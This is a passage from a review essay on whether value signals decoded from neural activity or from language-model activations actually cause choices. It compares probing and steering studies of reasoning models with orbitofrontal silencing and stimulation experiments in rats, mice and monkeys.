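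Okcu and colleagues fitted the weights twice. The first version used activations from the last three tokens of the prompt and the moves the model made when forced to answer without reasoning. The second used activations from the last three tokens of the reasoning and the moves the model made afterwards. On states left out of the fitting, the first version predicted 29.2% of moves and the second 45.2%. Random guessing among four moves would predict 25%.

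Okcu and colleagues caution against comparing the two percentages directly, because the moves made without reasoning were much more unevenly distributed. Always guessing the most common move would score better on those moves, so the two percentages have different baselines. The increase therefore does not show that reasoning sharpened the model's values.

Different labels also produce different values from the same activations. In a separate map with four rooms, the method predicted 45.4% of the model's own moves. When the researchers refitted the weights using the best possible moves instead, it predicted 96.0% of those. The activations contained enough information about the map to rank moves almost perfectly, but the model often did not act on that ranking. A value extracted from activations is therefore not necessarily one the model uses to choose.

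### When the model settled on a move

Okcu and colleagues looked for the commitment point by forcing the model to choose at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions. The average probability of the model's eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through, with a median of 524 tokens remaining. A clear decision appeared in the text in 753 cases, and in all but one the forced choice had settled before it appeared.

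By this definition every trace has a commitment point, even if the preference keeps changing at random until the end. The model changed its preferred move an average of 6.0 times per decision, over about 77 forced choices. If those changes were equally likely at any point, the median commitment point would be about 0.89. The observed median of 0.49 is much earlier, so the preference seems to settle, although mixing easy decisions that have no changes with hard ones that have many could also make the median earlier.

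Okcu and colleagues describe the settling as gradual, while Scalena and colleagues describe a sharp transition. The smooth rise in average probability doesn't show which description is right, because averaging may have produced it, as with the false ramp in EEG recordings. The six changes per decision are better evidence against a single sharp transition in the grid. Scalena and colleagues looked at individual traces but kept only those in which reasoning raised confidence by at least 0.5, and such traces are more likely to contain a large jump.

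The model rarely changed its preferred move because it had corrected a mistake about the map. At many points in the reasoning, the researchers asked it six questions about its situation, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Its preferred move changed 682 times in these decisions, but the correctness of any of the six answers changed in only 14 of those cases. A shift in how the model valued the moves could explain the other changes, but so could a shift in its plan or a stray phrase in the text.

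### Values fitted to moves and read after commitment

In all 1,276 decisions, the model's preferred move at the last forced choice in the trace matched the move it then made. The activations behind the 45.2% figure come from the end of the reasoning, after the model had settled on a move. The fitted values may therefore follow from the choice, because the fitting procedure gives weight to any feature of the activations that helps to predict moves, including features that appear only once a choice exists. They could also reflect a value that helped to cause the choice and persisted afterwards.

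How the method represents states makes this easier. Suppose the model moves from cell 1 to cell 2. The value meant to explain this move comes from activations recorded on visits to cell 2, after the model had decided where to go next. None of those activations were recorded while the model was choosing at cell 1, unless one of the moves there was blocked and would have left the model in cell 1.

Okcu and colleagues found that activations near the end of a stretch of reasoning indicate how strongly the model prefers one move. Near the goal, the right move may be obvious, so the model would end its reasoning there with a strong preference. A model that usually heads for the goal will usually move to cells where its next decision is easier, so weights that picked up only the strength of that next preference would predict its moves fairly well. The "value" of a cell would then be a by-product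 of the choice made there. Okcu and colleagues did not test this possibility, although they say their method recovers an inferred preference structure and not the model's true value function.

The same problem affects their main measure, the belief-action gap. Probes estimate the model's state, and the gap is the difference in fitted value between the best move for that estimated state and the move the model makes. For example, if going up has a value of 3.95 and going right has a value of 2.47, a model that goes right has a gap of 1.48. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, even though the probes became worse at locating the model. Reasoning may bring the model's moves into line with its values, but the gap would also tend to shrink if the later activations simply contained more information about the choice, because the researchers fitted the values to the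 same moves they used to calculate the gap.

To test whether a value drives the choice, researchers would need a probe that estimates the value of each available move from activations recorded while the model is deciding. They could then study the model's own changes of preference, track the values of rejected moves, and alter the values at different times.

| Test | Expected for a driving value | Expected for a post-choice value |
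|---|---|---|
| Follow a move's value as the forced choice switches to that move | It rises before the switch | It rises only with the switch or after it |
| Read the values of rejected moves while holding the chosen value fixed | They are readable before commitment | They are readable only after commitment, if at all |
| Lower the leading move's value before commitment | Close decisions switch | The choice stays the same |

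The first two tests could rule out a value signal that arrives too late to affect the choice, but an early signal might still have no influence. The third tests for influence directly, and its result would be most convincing if reversing the choice took a larger change when the fitted difference between the moves was larger.

### Editing the text and editing the activations

Okcu and colleagues tried to change the model's choice of move, not the fitted values. Their largest effects came from changing the written reasoning. In one experiment, they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. When forced to choose, the model gave the move from the added reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move from the original prompt 0.13 to 0.17.

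In another experiment, they added one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. They then changed activations instead, in a window of up to 12 tokens just before the forced answer. The table shows how often the model switched to the intended move.

| Intervention | Switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Sentence for the second choice, when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7 | 100% |
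| The same, when the eventual move had a probability of 0.95 or more | 62.5% |
| Replace the whole 12-token state with one from another decision | 20.8% |
| Replace a low-dimensional part of that state | 0% |
| Add a steering direction associated with the intended move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |

The steering direction did no better than a random one. The sentence may have succeeded so often simply because the model follows the latest claim in its own text without weighing the moves again. The researchers forced the answer immediately after the sentence, so the model could not check the claim and reject it. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the added text alone cannot be the main cause.

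The sentence often worked even when the model was almost certain of its move. A commitment point therefore marks where the preference stops changing if nobody interferes, but later information can still reverse it. So if a late intervention on value succeeds, it may have started a new decision instead of revealing what caused the original one.

The model may still use the information in these activations, even though editing them had weak effects. Okcu and colleagues make this point, noting that they tested only certain layers, directions and subspaces. They also had no steering direction known to work on this model, so they could not confirm that their method could change a move. Their edits left the activations at earlier tokens unchanged, and later layers could have used those to recover the original choice.

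They also tried to change something different from what they had decoded. A readout from the 12-token window predicted how decisive the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But knowing that a model strongly prefers some move does not tell us which move it prefers, so this result gives little reason to expect steering to select a particular direction of travel.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports a similar difficulty with carries in addition, which researchers can calculate exactly. When a person adds 27 and 15, for example, the units column produces a carry of 1. Probes could read such carries from the activations of Olmo-3 models, but replacing activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 test pairs. Dalton suggests that the model may spread the carry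 across many activations or represent it non-linearly. The experiment may also have targeted the wrong place, or the model may not add with carries as people do. A failed attempt to edit a value signal could have the same explanations.

Steering can change a model's answer if it starts before the written reasoning does. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that a linear probe could predict the final answer before the model had written any reasoning, and that steering along the probe's direction changed the answer. One reason may be that steering also changed the written reasoning, which then influenced the answer. They conclude that the direction probably represents task-relevant concepts that are enough, in context, to determine the answer, rather than a dedicated answer feature. If the same were true of a value probe, steering along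 its direction could change a choice by changing the model's representation of what the options are.

### Reading the next name instead of the final choice

Written reasoning creates a problem similar to the one gaze creates in brain recordings. Before a model writes the name of an option, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name. A probe that seems to detect the model's final answer may only be detecting the next option to be mentioned.

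Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separate these possibilities by training two probes on activations from the same position. One predicts the next candidate the model will name, and the other predicts its final answer. The method is informative only where the next candidate and the final answer differ, so they looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. They used only problems the model went on to solve and positions before it had named the right answer.

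Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles in which every candidate has the same role in the prompt. At 353 such positions in Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the next candidate with an accuracy of 0.966, while the other identified the final answer with an accuracy of only 0.221. The chance levels were 0.234 and 0.186. They differ because the next candidate at these positions is always a wrong one, which leaves one fewer possibility to guess from. After subtracting chance, the advantage of the next name over the final answer is

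(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70.

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.867 and 0.240. In Qwen3.5-4B, the pattern already appeared at layer 20 of 32, with accuracies of 0.906 and 0.212, so it was not confined to the last layer, where activations must predict the next token.

The final answer became easy to decode only as the model was about to write it. The probe's accuracy was at chance (0.182) sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, then rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. A researcher who tested only the last position might conclude that the probe had found a settled decision.

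The low score for the final answer could also mean that the probe was too insensitive. To check, Han and colleagues added a signal for the right answer to the activations and retrained the probe. It scored 0.975 with a strong signal, 0.317 with a signal a tenth as strong, and 0.221 with none. The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of that kind, but the model might represent its answer more weakly or in a different form.

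### A case where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. They tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU multiple-choice questions with its reasoning mode on, using a probe that combined activations from all the text so far. The probe predicted both the final answer and the next option the model would name, but it predicted the final answer much better. Its improvement over a simple baseline was 0.628 for the final answer and 0.230 for the next option.

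The probe could often identify the model's final option before the model first named it. Among questions with usable positions both before and after that mention, the probe identified the option 73% of the time before it and 90% afterwards. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe still tended to follow the model's answer, giving its letter 80% of the time and the correct letter 11% of the time.

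The two experiments differed in task, model, positions and type of probe, so nobody knows which difference reversed the result. The type of probe is a plausible cause. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes on single tokens decoded the final answer during reasoning at near-chance accuracy, while probes that combined many tokens succeeded. Han and colleagues tried to run a matched comparison, but on DecisionDepth the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably. They note that this failure is not evidence that the information is missing.

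Their attempt to establish causation by steering the model also failed. They first checked whether steering could change the answer just before the model wrote it, when this should have been easiest. It changed none of 400 answers, so they treated the experiment as uninterpretable rather than concluding that the decoded signal had no effect.

In an exploratory test, they then replaced the model's whole activation state at layer 20, just before it named candidate B, with one recorded just before it named candidate C. The model then named C in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, close to the 0.3% without any intervention. This suggests that the option the model mentions next can change without changing its choice. Han and colleagues caution that they had not fixed in advance how large an effect on the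 final answer would matter, and that they would expect a state recorded just before a name to produce that name.

### Two targets for a value probe

A value probe is open to the same confusion. If the story is worth 7 to the model and the formula 4, a probe can score well by detecting which one the model is about to mention and returning that option's number. At the end of its reasoning, the model usually names the option it will take, so this probe would look like a readout of chosen value.

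Researchers could adapt the two-target method by training one probe to predict the value of the option named next and another to predict the value of the option finally chosen. A third probe could predict the value of a fixed option, such as the one listed first in the prompt. The table shows the correct output of each probe at different moments, assuming the prompt lists the story first.

| Target of the probe | Formula named next, story chosen | Story named next, formula chosen | Story named next and chosen |
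|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the next option named | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Value of the option finally chosen | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Value of the option listed first | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The last column cannot distinguish the targets, so the comparison has to use moments when the model is about to name an option it will not choose. Even then, the values of the chosen and rejected options may be correlated, as in the worked example with uniform values, so researchers would need to hold one fixed while varying the other. They would also need many options, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising one number for each name.

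The values that a probe is trained to predict should come from separate decisions made in other contexts, to reduce the risk that they reflect the choice the probe is supposed to explain. Each probe would need its own chance level, and if a probe failed, the researcher would have to check that it could detect an artificial signal.

If the probe accurately predicted the final choice before the commitment point, at moments when the model was about to name another option, the next mention could not explain its success. The model might still favour an option for some other reason, with the value following from that preference. To settle this, researchers would have to intervene and measure the effect on the next option named separately from the effect on the final choice. Otherwise, they could shift the apparent value from 7 to 4 by making the model mention the formula, while the model still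 wrote the story. Changing the activations on the words that describe each option, before the reasoning begins, avoids part of this problem.

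## Stimulating and silencing value signals in animals

Recordings show which value signals are present while an animal chooses. To find out whether the choice depends on those signals, experimenters have to silence or stimulate the region that carries them. Silencing tests whether the animal needs the region, and stimulation tests whether extra activity there is enough to change what the animal picks. Researchers have done both in the orbitofrontal cortex, and the results from rats, mice and monkeys conflict.

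### A task that separates choosing from learning

In most experiments, an animal learns about the same things it chooses between, so it could use a single value for both learning and choosing. Miller and colleagues trained rats on a two-step task that separates these two uses.

The rat pokes its nose into a central port to start a trial, then enters a left or right choice port. Each choice port opens one of two outcome ports, and only the outcome ports give water. For some rats, the left choice port opens the left outcome port on 80% of trials and the right outcome port on the other 20%, while the right choice port does the reverse. Other rats have the opposite pairing. A sound indicates which outcome port is open, and the rat has to go there to find out whether it gets water. One outcome port gives water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap at unpredictable moments.

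The rat never chooses between the outcome ports, but it has to keep learning what they are worth. It does choose between the choice ports, and it can work out their values without learning them separately. If V(*o*) is the learned value of outcome port *o*, and P(*o* | *c*) is the probability that choice port *c* opens it, the value of the choice port is

Q(*c*) = Σ P(*o* | *c*) · V(*o*).

Suppose the left outcome port has a value of 0.7 and the right one 0.3. The left choice port then has a value of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the right one 0.38. When a rat chooses left, the right outcome port opens one time in five. The rat has then chosen a port with a value of 0.62 but is waiting for water at one with a value of 0.3. In an ordinary task the two values would be equal, and a cell that tracked either would count as a chosen-value cell.

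This reasoning requires that the rats work out the choice ports' values in this way, and the uncommon transitions provide a test. Suppose a rat goes left, ends up at the right outcome port and gets water. A rat that simply repeats rewarded choices will go left again. A rat that plans will tend to go right, because the right choice port usually leads to the outcome port that just gave water. All 19 rats showed the planning pattern, along with a general tendency to repeat their choices. Adding components that learn the choice ports' values directly from reward did not improve the fit of Miller and colleagues' model.

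### Values at the outcome port

Miller and colleagues then recorded 477 units in the orbitofrontal cortex of six of the rats. They counted each unit's impulses in 200-millisecond windows and fitted the counts with one regression on ten variables. Three of these were the value of the outcome port the rat visited, the difference in value between the two choice ports on the next trial, and the value of the choice port the rat then took. The other seven covered the rat's movements, the reward and their combinations.

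As the rats entered the outcome port, 36% of units tracked that port's value. At most 7% of units tracked the difference in value between the choice ports, and at most 13% tracked the value of the chosen port. Chance would produce about 1%. Slow drift in firing is unlikely to explain the 36%, because the researchers compared each result with results from the same data after shifting the trial labels along the session, which preserves drift but breaks the match between trials and firing.

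These recordings suggest that the region is more involved in learning than in choosing. They don't rule out a role in choosing, because signals that could support a choice were present, though weak, and a choice might depend on a small group of cells.

### Silencing the region at different moments

In nine other rats, Miller and colleagues gave neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex a protein that suppresses their activity when exposed to light. On a small share of trials, they switched on the light while the rat was at the outcome port, after it left the port and before its next choice, or throughout both periods. They measured the effect with a planning index, which captures how strongly past outcomes influence later choices in the way planning predicts.

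Silencing the region while the rat was at the outcome port reduced the index on the next trial (p = 0.0007). Silencing it between the outcome and the next choice had no detectable effect (p = 0.64). Silencing it throughout both periods reduced the index (p = 0.007). In four rats that had the optical fibres but not the protein, the light made no significant difference.

The timing seems to show that the region matters for learning, but a rat might make its next choice while still drinking. Silencing at the outcome port could then disrupt that choice, and the later silencing would come after the rat had already chosen. To separate learning from choice, Miller and colleagues looked at how far back through earlier trials the disruption extended.

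### What the rats lost

They built artificial rats from their model of the behaviour and impaired them in three ways. To do this, they wrote the learning rule for the visited outcome port so that the old value and the new reward had separate weights:

V ← α_v · V + α_r · R + (1 − α_v − α_r) · 0.5,

where R is 1 if the rat gets water and 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 is the average reward for choosing at random. If α_v is 0.6 and α_r is 0.4, the last term vanishes and the rule becomes V + 0.4 × (R − V), which is the usual correction by a prediction error. Lowering α_v alone makes the rat partly forget what it expected while still registering what it got.

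The impairments have different effects because the old value summarizes earlier outcomes. If a rat visits the same outcome port on every trial, then with the weights above, the latest outcome contributes 0.40 to the port's new value, the one before it 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24, and the one before that about 0.14. Miller and colleagues simulated each impairment by multiplying one parameter by 0.3. The table shows how much each outcome then influences the next choice, relative to an unimpaired choice.

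| Simulated impairment | Latest outcome | One trial earlier | Two trials earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Values count for less in the choice | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Reward counts for less in learning | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Old value counts for less in learning | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The real rats' results resembled the last row. Silencing at the outcome port did not detectably change the influence of the latest outcome (p = 0.2), but it weakened the influence of the two outcomes before that (p = 0.004 and p = 0.02). The rats could still learn from the water they had just received, so Miller and colleagues conclude that the learning happens in another region, to which the orbitofrontal cortex supplies the expected value.

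The second and fourth rows of the table differ only in the column for the latest outcome. The conclusion that silencing removed value from learning but not from choice therefore depends on a null result in nine rats, and a modest effect on the latest outcome could have gone undetected. Silencing before the next choice had no effect, and the recordings showed a strong signal at the outcome port. Both findings make the learning account more likely.

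If the account is right, this is a clear case of a genuine value signal with a function other than driving the present choice. It resembles the critic's output in an actor-critic network, which affects later actions but not the current one. But the model also needs the outcome ports' values at the time of choice, to calculate Q. The rats chose normally with the region silenced during that period, so those values, or a choice already based on them, must have been available elsewhere.

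### Mice that need the region to choose

In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues report a very different result in mice. They adapted the monkeys' juice task by replacing coloured squares with smells. Each mouse chose between water and sugar water in varying amounts. Each odour stood for one drink, and its concentration indicated the amount. The two odours came from the left and right for 2.8 seconds, and the mouse then licked one of two spouts. In ordinary conditions, the mice traded quality against quantity much as monkeys do, although less consistently.

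The researchers silenced the lateral orbital area, part of the region that Miller and colleagues studied in rats. They used light to excite inhibitory neurons there from the start of the offers until the choice. In all seven mice, choices became noisier, and the relative value of the two drinks varied much more from session to session. Three mice without the light-sensitive protein chose normally when the light was on, so the other mice were not just reacting to a flash near their eyes.

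The erratic relative values are partly the same finding as the noisier choices. Researchers calculate relative value by dividing one fitted coefficient by the steepness of the choice curve, so when the curve flattens, a small bias in that coefficient produces a large change in relative value. At a steepness of 1.2, about the average for these mice, a bias of 0.5 multiplies the relative value by 1.5. At a steepness of 0.6, the same bias multiplies it by 2.3.

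With the region silenced, the mice also relied more on habits such as licking the same side or repeating their last choice. Ballesta and colleagues point out that the experiment shows these mice needed the region for normal choices, but doesn't show whether they had lost the values of the offers or the ability to compare them.

### Species, task or kind of value

The simplest explanation for the conflict is that mice and rats use the region differently. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) supports this with a task closer to the juice task. The researchers silenced the middle part of rats' orbitofrontal cortex while the rats chose between goods, and their choices did not change. The silencing was effective, because it changed the same rats' behavior in another task, in which each reward takes more work than the last. In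 an earlier experiment, the same group silenced the lateral part and also found no change in choices.

These results make it harder to attribute the lack of effect to the task. One proposal is that the orbitofrontal cortex matters specifically for choices between different kinds of goods, such as two flavours. This could explain why Miller and colleagues' rats were unaffected, since they were offered only water, but Gardner and colleagues' rats chose between goods and were also unaffected.

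The method of silencing may also partly explain why the results differed. Kuwabara and colleagues excited inhibitory cells because this often shuts a region down more completely. If Miller and colleagues silenced only some of the neurons, the rest might have been enough for choosing but not for learning.

The experiments also differ in the kind of value involved. The outcome ports' values changed all the time, whereas the mice knew the two drinks well and only the amounts varied. This difference alone can't explain all three results. If animals need the region only when values are changing, the mice should have chosen normally without it. If they need it only when values are stable, losing it should have impaired Gardner and colleagues' rats.

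Miller and colleagues suggest a broader role for the orbitofrontal cortex that could fit all the data. It may help whenever an animal combines what it knows with new information to revise what it will do. This would look like learning in the two-step task, where it would happen between an outcome and the next choice, and like deliberation in a juice task, where it might happen after the offers appear. Two further experiments on rats fit the idea. Rats that have just eaten their fill of one flavour normally shift their choices away from it, and silencing the orbitofrontal cortex impairs this shift. Rats' preferences between two newly paired flavours normally settle over a session, and silencing the region impairs that too.

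The weakness of this proposal is its flexibility. If revision can happen at any point in a trial, a researcher can explain an effect of silencing by saying that the animal was revising its plans, and a null result by saying that it wasn't. Testing the proposal would require an independent sign of when revision takes place.

Results from experiments on monkeys are also mixed. Setogawa and colleagues trained two monkeys to choose between targets that indicated how many drops of liquid they would receive and how many trials they would have to work for them. The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons, at sites where they had recorded value signals. The monkeys then chose the worse option more often, but only when the two options were close in value. They also took longer to make close decisions, but their reaction times for easy ones stayed about the same, which is evidence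 against a general problem with movement.

If a value signal drives choice, damaging it should affect close decisions first, so this result supports a role in choice. It does not establish that the monkeys lost a value signal, because anything that makes decisions less precise will also affect close ones first. Miller and colleagues cite evidence against such a role. In a task with three options whose rewards changed, lesions that destroyed cells in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex but spared the fibres passing through it impaired neither learning nor choice. Lesions in a neighbouring region did impair learning. Miller and colleagues suggest that the rat orbitofrontal cortex may combine functions that are divided between these two regions in monkeys.

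### Stimulating while one offer is on the screen

In some parts of the brain, an experimenter can use an electrode to bias a decision toward a chosen option. In a visual area that processes motion, neurons that respond most to the same direction are grouped in small columns, so a weak current in one column makes a monkey more likely to report movement in that direction. The orbitofrontal cortex has no such columns, and its neurons for juice A and juice B lie side by side, so a current excites both.

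*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments designed to avoid this problem. Shi (2021) describes both in detail in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*. In the first experiment, two monkeys saw the offers one after the other, each for half a second. On about half the trials, the researchers passed a current through the orbitofrontal cortex during one of the offers.

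At 100 microamperes (millionths of an ampere) or more, stimulation during the first offer pushed choices towards the second offer. Stimulation during the second offer pushed them towards the first and also made choices noisier. Both effects shrank as the researchers reduced the current to 50 and then 25 microamperes.

Shi proposes two explanations for why exciting the neurons biases choices against the juice on the screen. One is that neurons respond less to extra input as their firing rises. The cells for the juice on the screen are already active, so the current adds fewer impulses to them than to the cells for the absent juice.

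The other explanation is that a strong current overrides natural activity. Suppose it takes over a fraction *h* of the cells for each juice and makes them signal a fixed value V_H, whatever the monkey sees. If juice A is on the screen, the comparison changes from V_A against V_B to

V_A · (1 − *h*) + *h* · V_H against V_B + *h* · V_H.

The artificial contributions cancel, so the current lowers juice A's value relative to juice B's by *h* · V_A. If both juices are worth 6, the current controls one fifth of the cells, and V_H is 5, juice A has a value of 5.8 and juice B has a value of 7.

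On either account, the current causes the bias by distorting the value of an offer while the monkey is taking it in. In the *Peer Review File* published with the study, a referee objected that currents this strong may also act on nerve fibres passing through the area, and Ballesta and colleagues conceded that they couldn't rule this out.

### Stimulating while both offers are on the screen

The second experiment used a current of 50 microamperes, with both offers visible for a second. If the current raises the values of both juices equally, the monkey's choice should not change. The researchers made the increases unequal by using the way offer value cells adjust to the range of values on offer.

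Suppose the offers of juice A in a session cover a range of 10 units of value and those of juice B a range of 5. After adapting, both groups of cells use the same range of firing rates, say 20 impulses a second. One extra impulse then stands for half a unit of juice A but only a quarter of a unit of juice B. In general, the change in a juice's value is

δV = (δr / Δr) · ΔV,

where δr is the increase in firing, Δr the range of firing rates and ΔV the range of values. If the current adds 2 impulses a second to every cell, juice A gains 1 unit and juice B gains 0.5. The monkey should therefore shift towards the juice with the wider range.

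As predicted, the shift in choices over 97 sessions correlated with the difference between the ranges, at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other. The difference in range therefore accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the shift in the first monkey and 8% in the second. The monkeys also responded faster with the current on, as they normally do when the juice they choose is worth more.

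The direction of the shift points to option value. Of the three groups of cells, only offer value cells should bias choices toward the juice with the wider range when excited. This is because cells that encode the chosen juice do not adapt to the range of values, and chosen value cells adapt to the larger of the two ranges, whichever juice the monkey takes.

This also partly answers Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's objection that stimulation can change the choices of an animal that computes no values. A current that only pushed the monkey towards one juice or one side would push it the same way regardless of the ranges. Shi reports that the researchers sometimes changed only the amounts of juice between two consecutive sessions, keeping the same juices and leaving the electrode in place, and that neither the juices nor the electrode's position explained the effect.

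A referee raised a more specific alternative, that a monkey confused by the current might fall back on its usual choice. This would produce the same shift, because the juice with the wider range also tended to be the one the monkey chose more often in that session. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only sessions in which the monkey had split its choices almost evenly, and the effect remained.

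The argument still assumes that the current reaches about as many cells for one juice as for the other, and that most of these cells fire more as value rises. If half of them fired less, the effects of the extra impulses would cancel out. Nobody observed the cells during stimulation, but earlier recordings suggest that about three quarters of offer value cells fire more for higher values, so the second assumption is reasonable.

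### A weak current that only makes choices noisier

The first experiment did not show where the monkeys compared the two values. Strong stimulation made choices noisier only when applied during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two, but a current that strong might have had this effect by disturbing another region. The same referee saw evidence against a comparison in the orbitofrontal cortex. The referee reasoned that if the region held the first offer's value while the second was on the screen, current applied then should have disturbed both values and produced little bias, yet the bias was as large as when the current was applied during the first offer. The researchers replied that the first value may persist in a different form, as a change in the starting activity of the cells that encode the chosen juice.

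In their 2022 study, Ballesta and colleagues repeated the sequential task with currents of only 5 to 15 microamperes. They reasoned that a manipulation can make choices noisier by adding noise to the values, disrupting the comparison or interfering with the movement. If they could rule out effects on the values and the movement, only the comparison would remain.

In 42 sessions with stimulation during the second offer, choices became noisier, but the relative value of the juices and the preference for the first or second offer did not change. In 49 sessions with stimulation during the first offer, choices did not become significantly noisier. The current had no detectable effect on error rates or response times, so the monkeys had probably not lost interest. Unlike the mice, they did not resort to repeating a choice or favouring one side. The current is unlikely to have interfered with movement,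 because neurons in this part of the monkey brain do not represent where the animal will look, and a current this weak should not spread far.

It is harder to rule out that the current added noise to the values, raising an offer's value on some trials and lowering it on others. That would make choices noisier without shifting them on average. The main evidence against this comes from the sessions with stimulation during the first offer, where choices should also have become noisier but did not. This inference assumes that the brain's estimate of the second offer is no easier to disturb than its estimate of the first. With that qualification, the two monkey studies suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex both supplies the values used in the choice and helps compare them.

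### Telling signals apart in a mixed population

If silencing a brain region impairs an animal's choices, the animal may need that region only for attention or for remembering the rules. When silencing has no effect, the region may still contribute to choices in ordinary conditions, because another region that can also compare the options might take over when the first is silenced. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that the medial prefrontal cortex, part of the striatum and part of the thalamus also carry subjective values, and that manipulating each of them affects decisions.

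Stimulation has a different limitation because the activity it adds is artificial. A current makes neighbouring cells fire together in patterns that may never occur naturally, and later stages of the decision may respond to these patterns differently than to an attractive offer. A change in choices during stimulation is therefore not evidence that the stimulated region's normal activity has the same effect.

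Neither method isolates one signal when cells with different signals lie side by side. In their reply to the referees, Ballesta and colleagues assume that the current affects offer value, chosen value and chosen juice cells alike. They attribute the biases to offer value cells because exciting those cells is enough to explain the biases, and because existing models do not explain why exciting the others would produce either one. Miller and colleagues likewise silenced every signal in the area the light reached, including a reward signal that was stronger than the value signal. They attributed the effect to the loss of the value signal because the rats' behaviour resembled one of three simulations. Both studies rely on a model of behaviour to separate the signals, so their conclusions could be wrong if the researchers left out the correct explanation.

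The prediction table for driving and post-choice values assumes that an experimenter can lower the value of one option without changing anything else. None of these experiments did that, though genetic methods may eventually allow it in mice. Kuwabara and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the cells that encode offers, chosen values and choices belong to different anatomical types. If they do, researchers could silence the offer value cells and leave the others active. If a single type of cell carries all three signals, researchers would have to select individual neurons by what each encodes.

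## Changing the value of one option at a time in a language model

None of the animal experiments changed the value of one option alone. This is easier in a language model, because a researcher can steer only the words that describe one task. Gilg and colleagues did this with Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google.

### From choices to utilities

To measure how much the model values each task, they adapted a method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Utility Engineering* (2025). Mazeika and colleagues described 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, usually collected ten answers to each prompt, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the results.

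The order of the events matters because models often favour one letter when the choice is close. On such pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever event came first. A model that always answers "A" chooses each event half the time once the two orders are combined, so the fit gives the events equal values. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. The habit could also override a weak preference, which then would not show up in the fitted values.

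Testing every pair is impractical because 10,000 tasks form about 50 million pairs. So the algorithm mostly compares tasks whose current estimates are close, since those outcomes are the hardest to predict. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a blog post on an earlier stage of Gilg and colleagues' project, reports that about 15 comparisons per task gave stable results. The utilities from three repeat runs correlated with the originals at 0.94.

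Mazeika and colleagues asked models what they would prefer, whereas Gilg and colleagues made Gemma act on its choice. Each prompt contained two tasks and an instruction to choose one, name it and complete it. The tasks came from sources such as chat logs, mathematics competitions and collections of harmful requests. According to the post, Gemma strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

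### Training the probe on one task at a time

The pairwise choices supply only the utilities that the probe learns to predict. Gilg and colleagues recorded the activations separately, giving Gemma a prompt with a single task and reading its activations at the marker that closes the user's message. In the earlier version, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the utilities of new tasks. The probe identified the preferred task in 77% of pairs. The best achievable score was about 87%, because the utilities did not fit every choice.

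This design weakens the post-choice explanation. When Gemma reads only a request for a story, it hasn't chosen the story over a spreadsheet formula, so the probe can't be detecting the result of that choice. It must be detecting something about the story alone, and an option value also describes a single option.

In a comment on the post, a reader suggested that the probe might instead detect what is "likely to appear in the answer". The author replied that the probe scores each task from a prompt that asks the model to complete only that task. This is a good reply for ordinary tasks, because the story and the formula would each be the subject of the answer in their own prompts, so the reader's suggestion cannot explain why one scores higher. As a control, the reader had also proposed having the model select one of two statements about Abraham Lincoln, to see whether the probe predicted that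 choice just as well. The author gave no result for this control in the reply.

Even when given a single task, the model can choose to help or refuse. Gemma may already have chosen to refuse by the end of a harmful request, and the probe could be detecting that choice. Harmful requests also have the lowest fitted utilities, so detecting refusals would make the probe more accurate even if Gemma had no representation of value.

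Refusals probably don't account for most of what the probe learned. Gilg and colleagues refitted the utilities and the probe without one set of harmful requests. The new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the old one, where 1 means identical directions. However, the omitted set contained only a tenth of the training tasks, and the remaining tasks still included requests that a model might refuse. A stricter test would train and evaluate the probe only on tasks that the model never refuses.

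The probe might also have learned to recognise popular topics. To test this, the researchers changed the model's preferences and left the tasks as they were. They might tell the model that it hates cheese, or that it loves cheese and finds mathematics tedious, and then give it a mathematics problem about cheese. When the preferences opposed each other, as in the second example, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices.

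In another test, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence changed, describing either a fascination with a subject or a dislike of it. When the probe's scores for the two versions were compared, the task on that subject ranked first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases. Because the task stayed the same, its topic cannot explain the change in score. However, the added sentences change the context, and Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hold every descriptive feature of it fixed.

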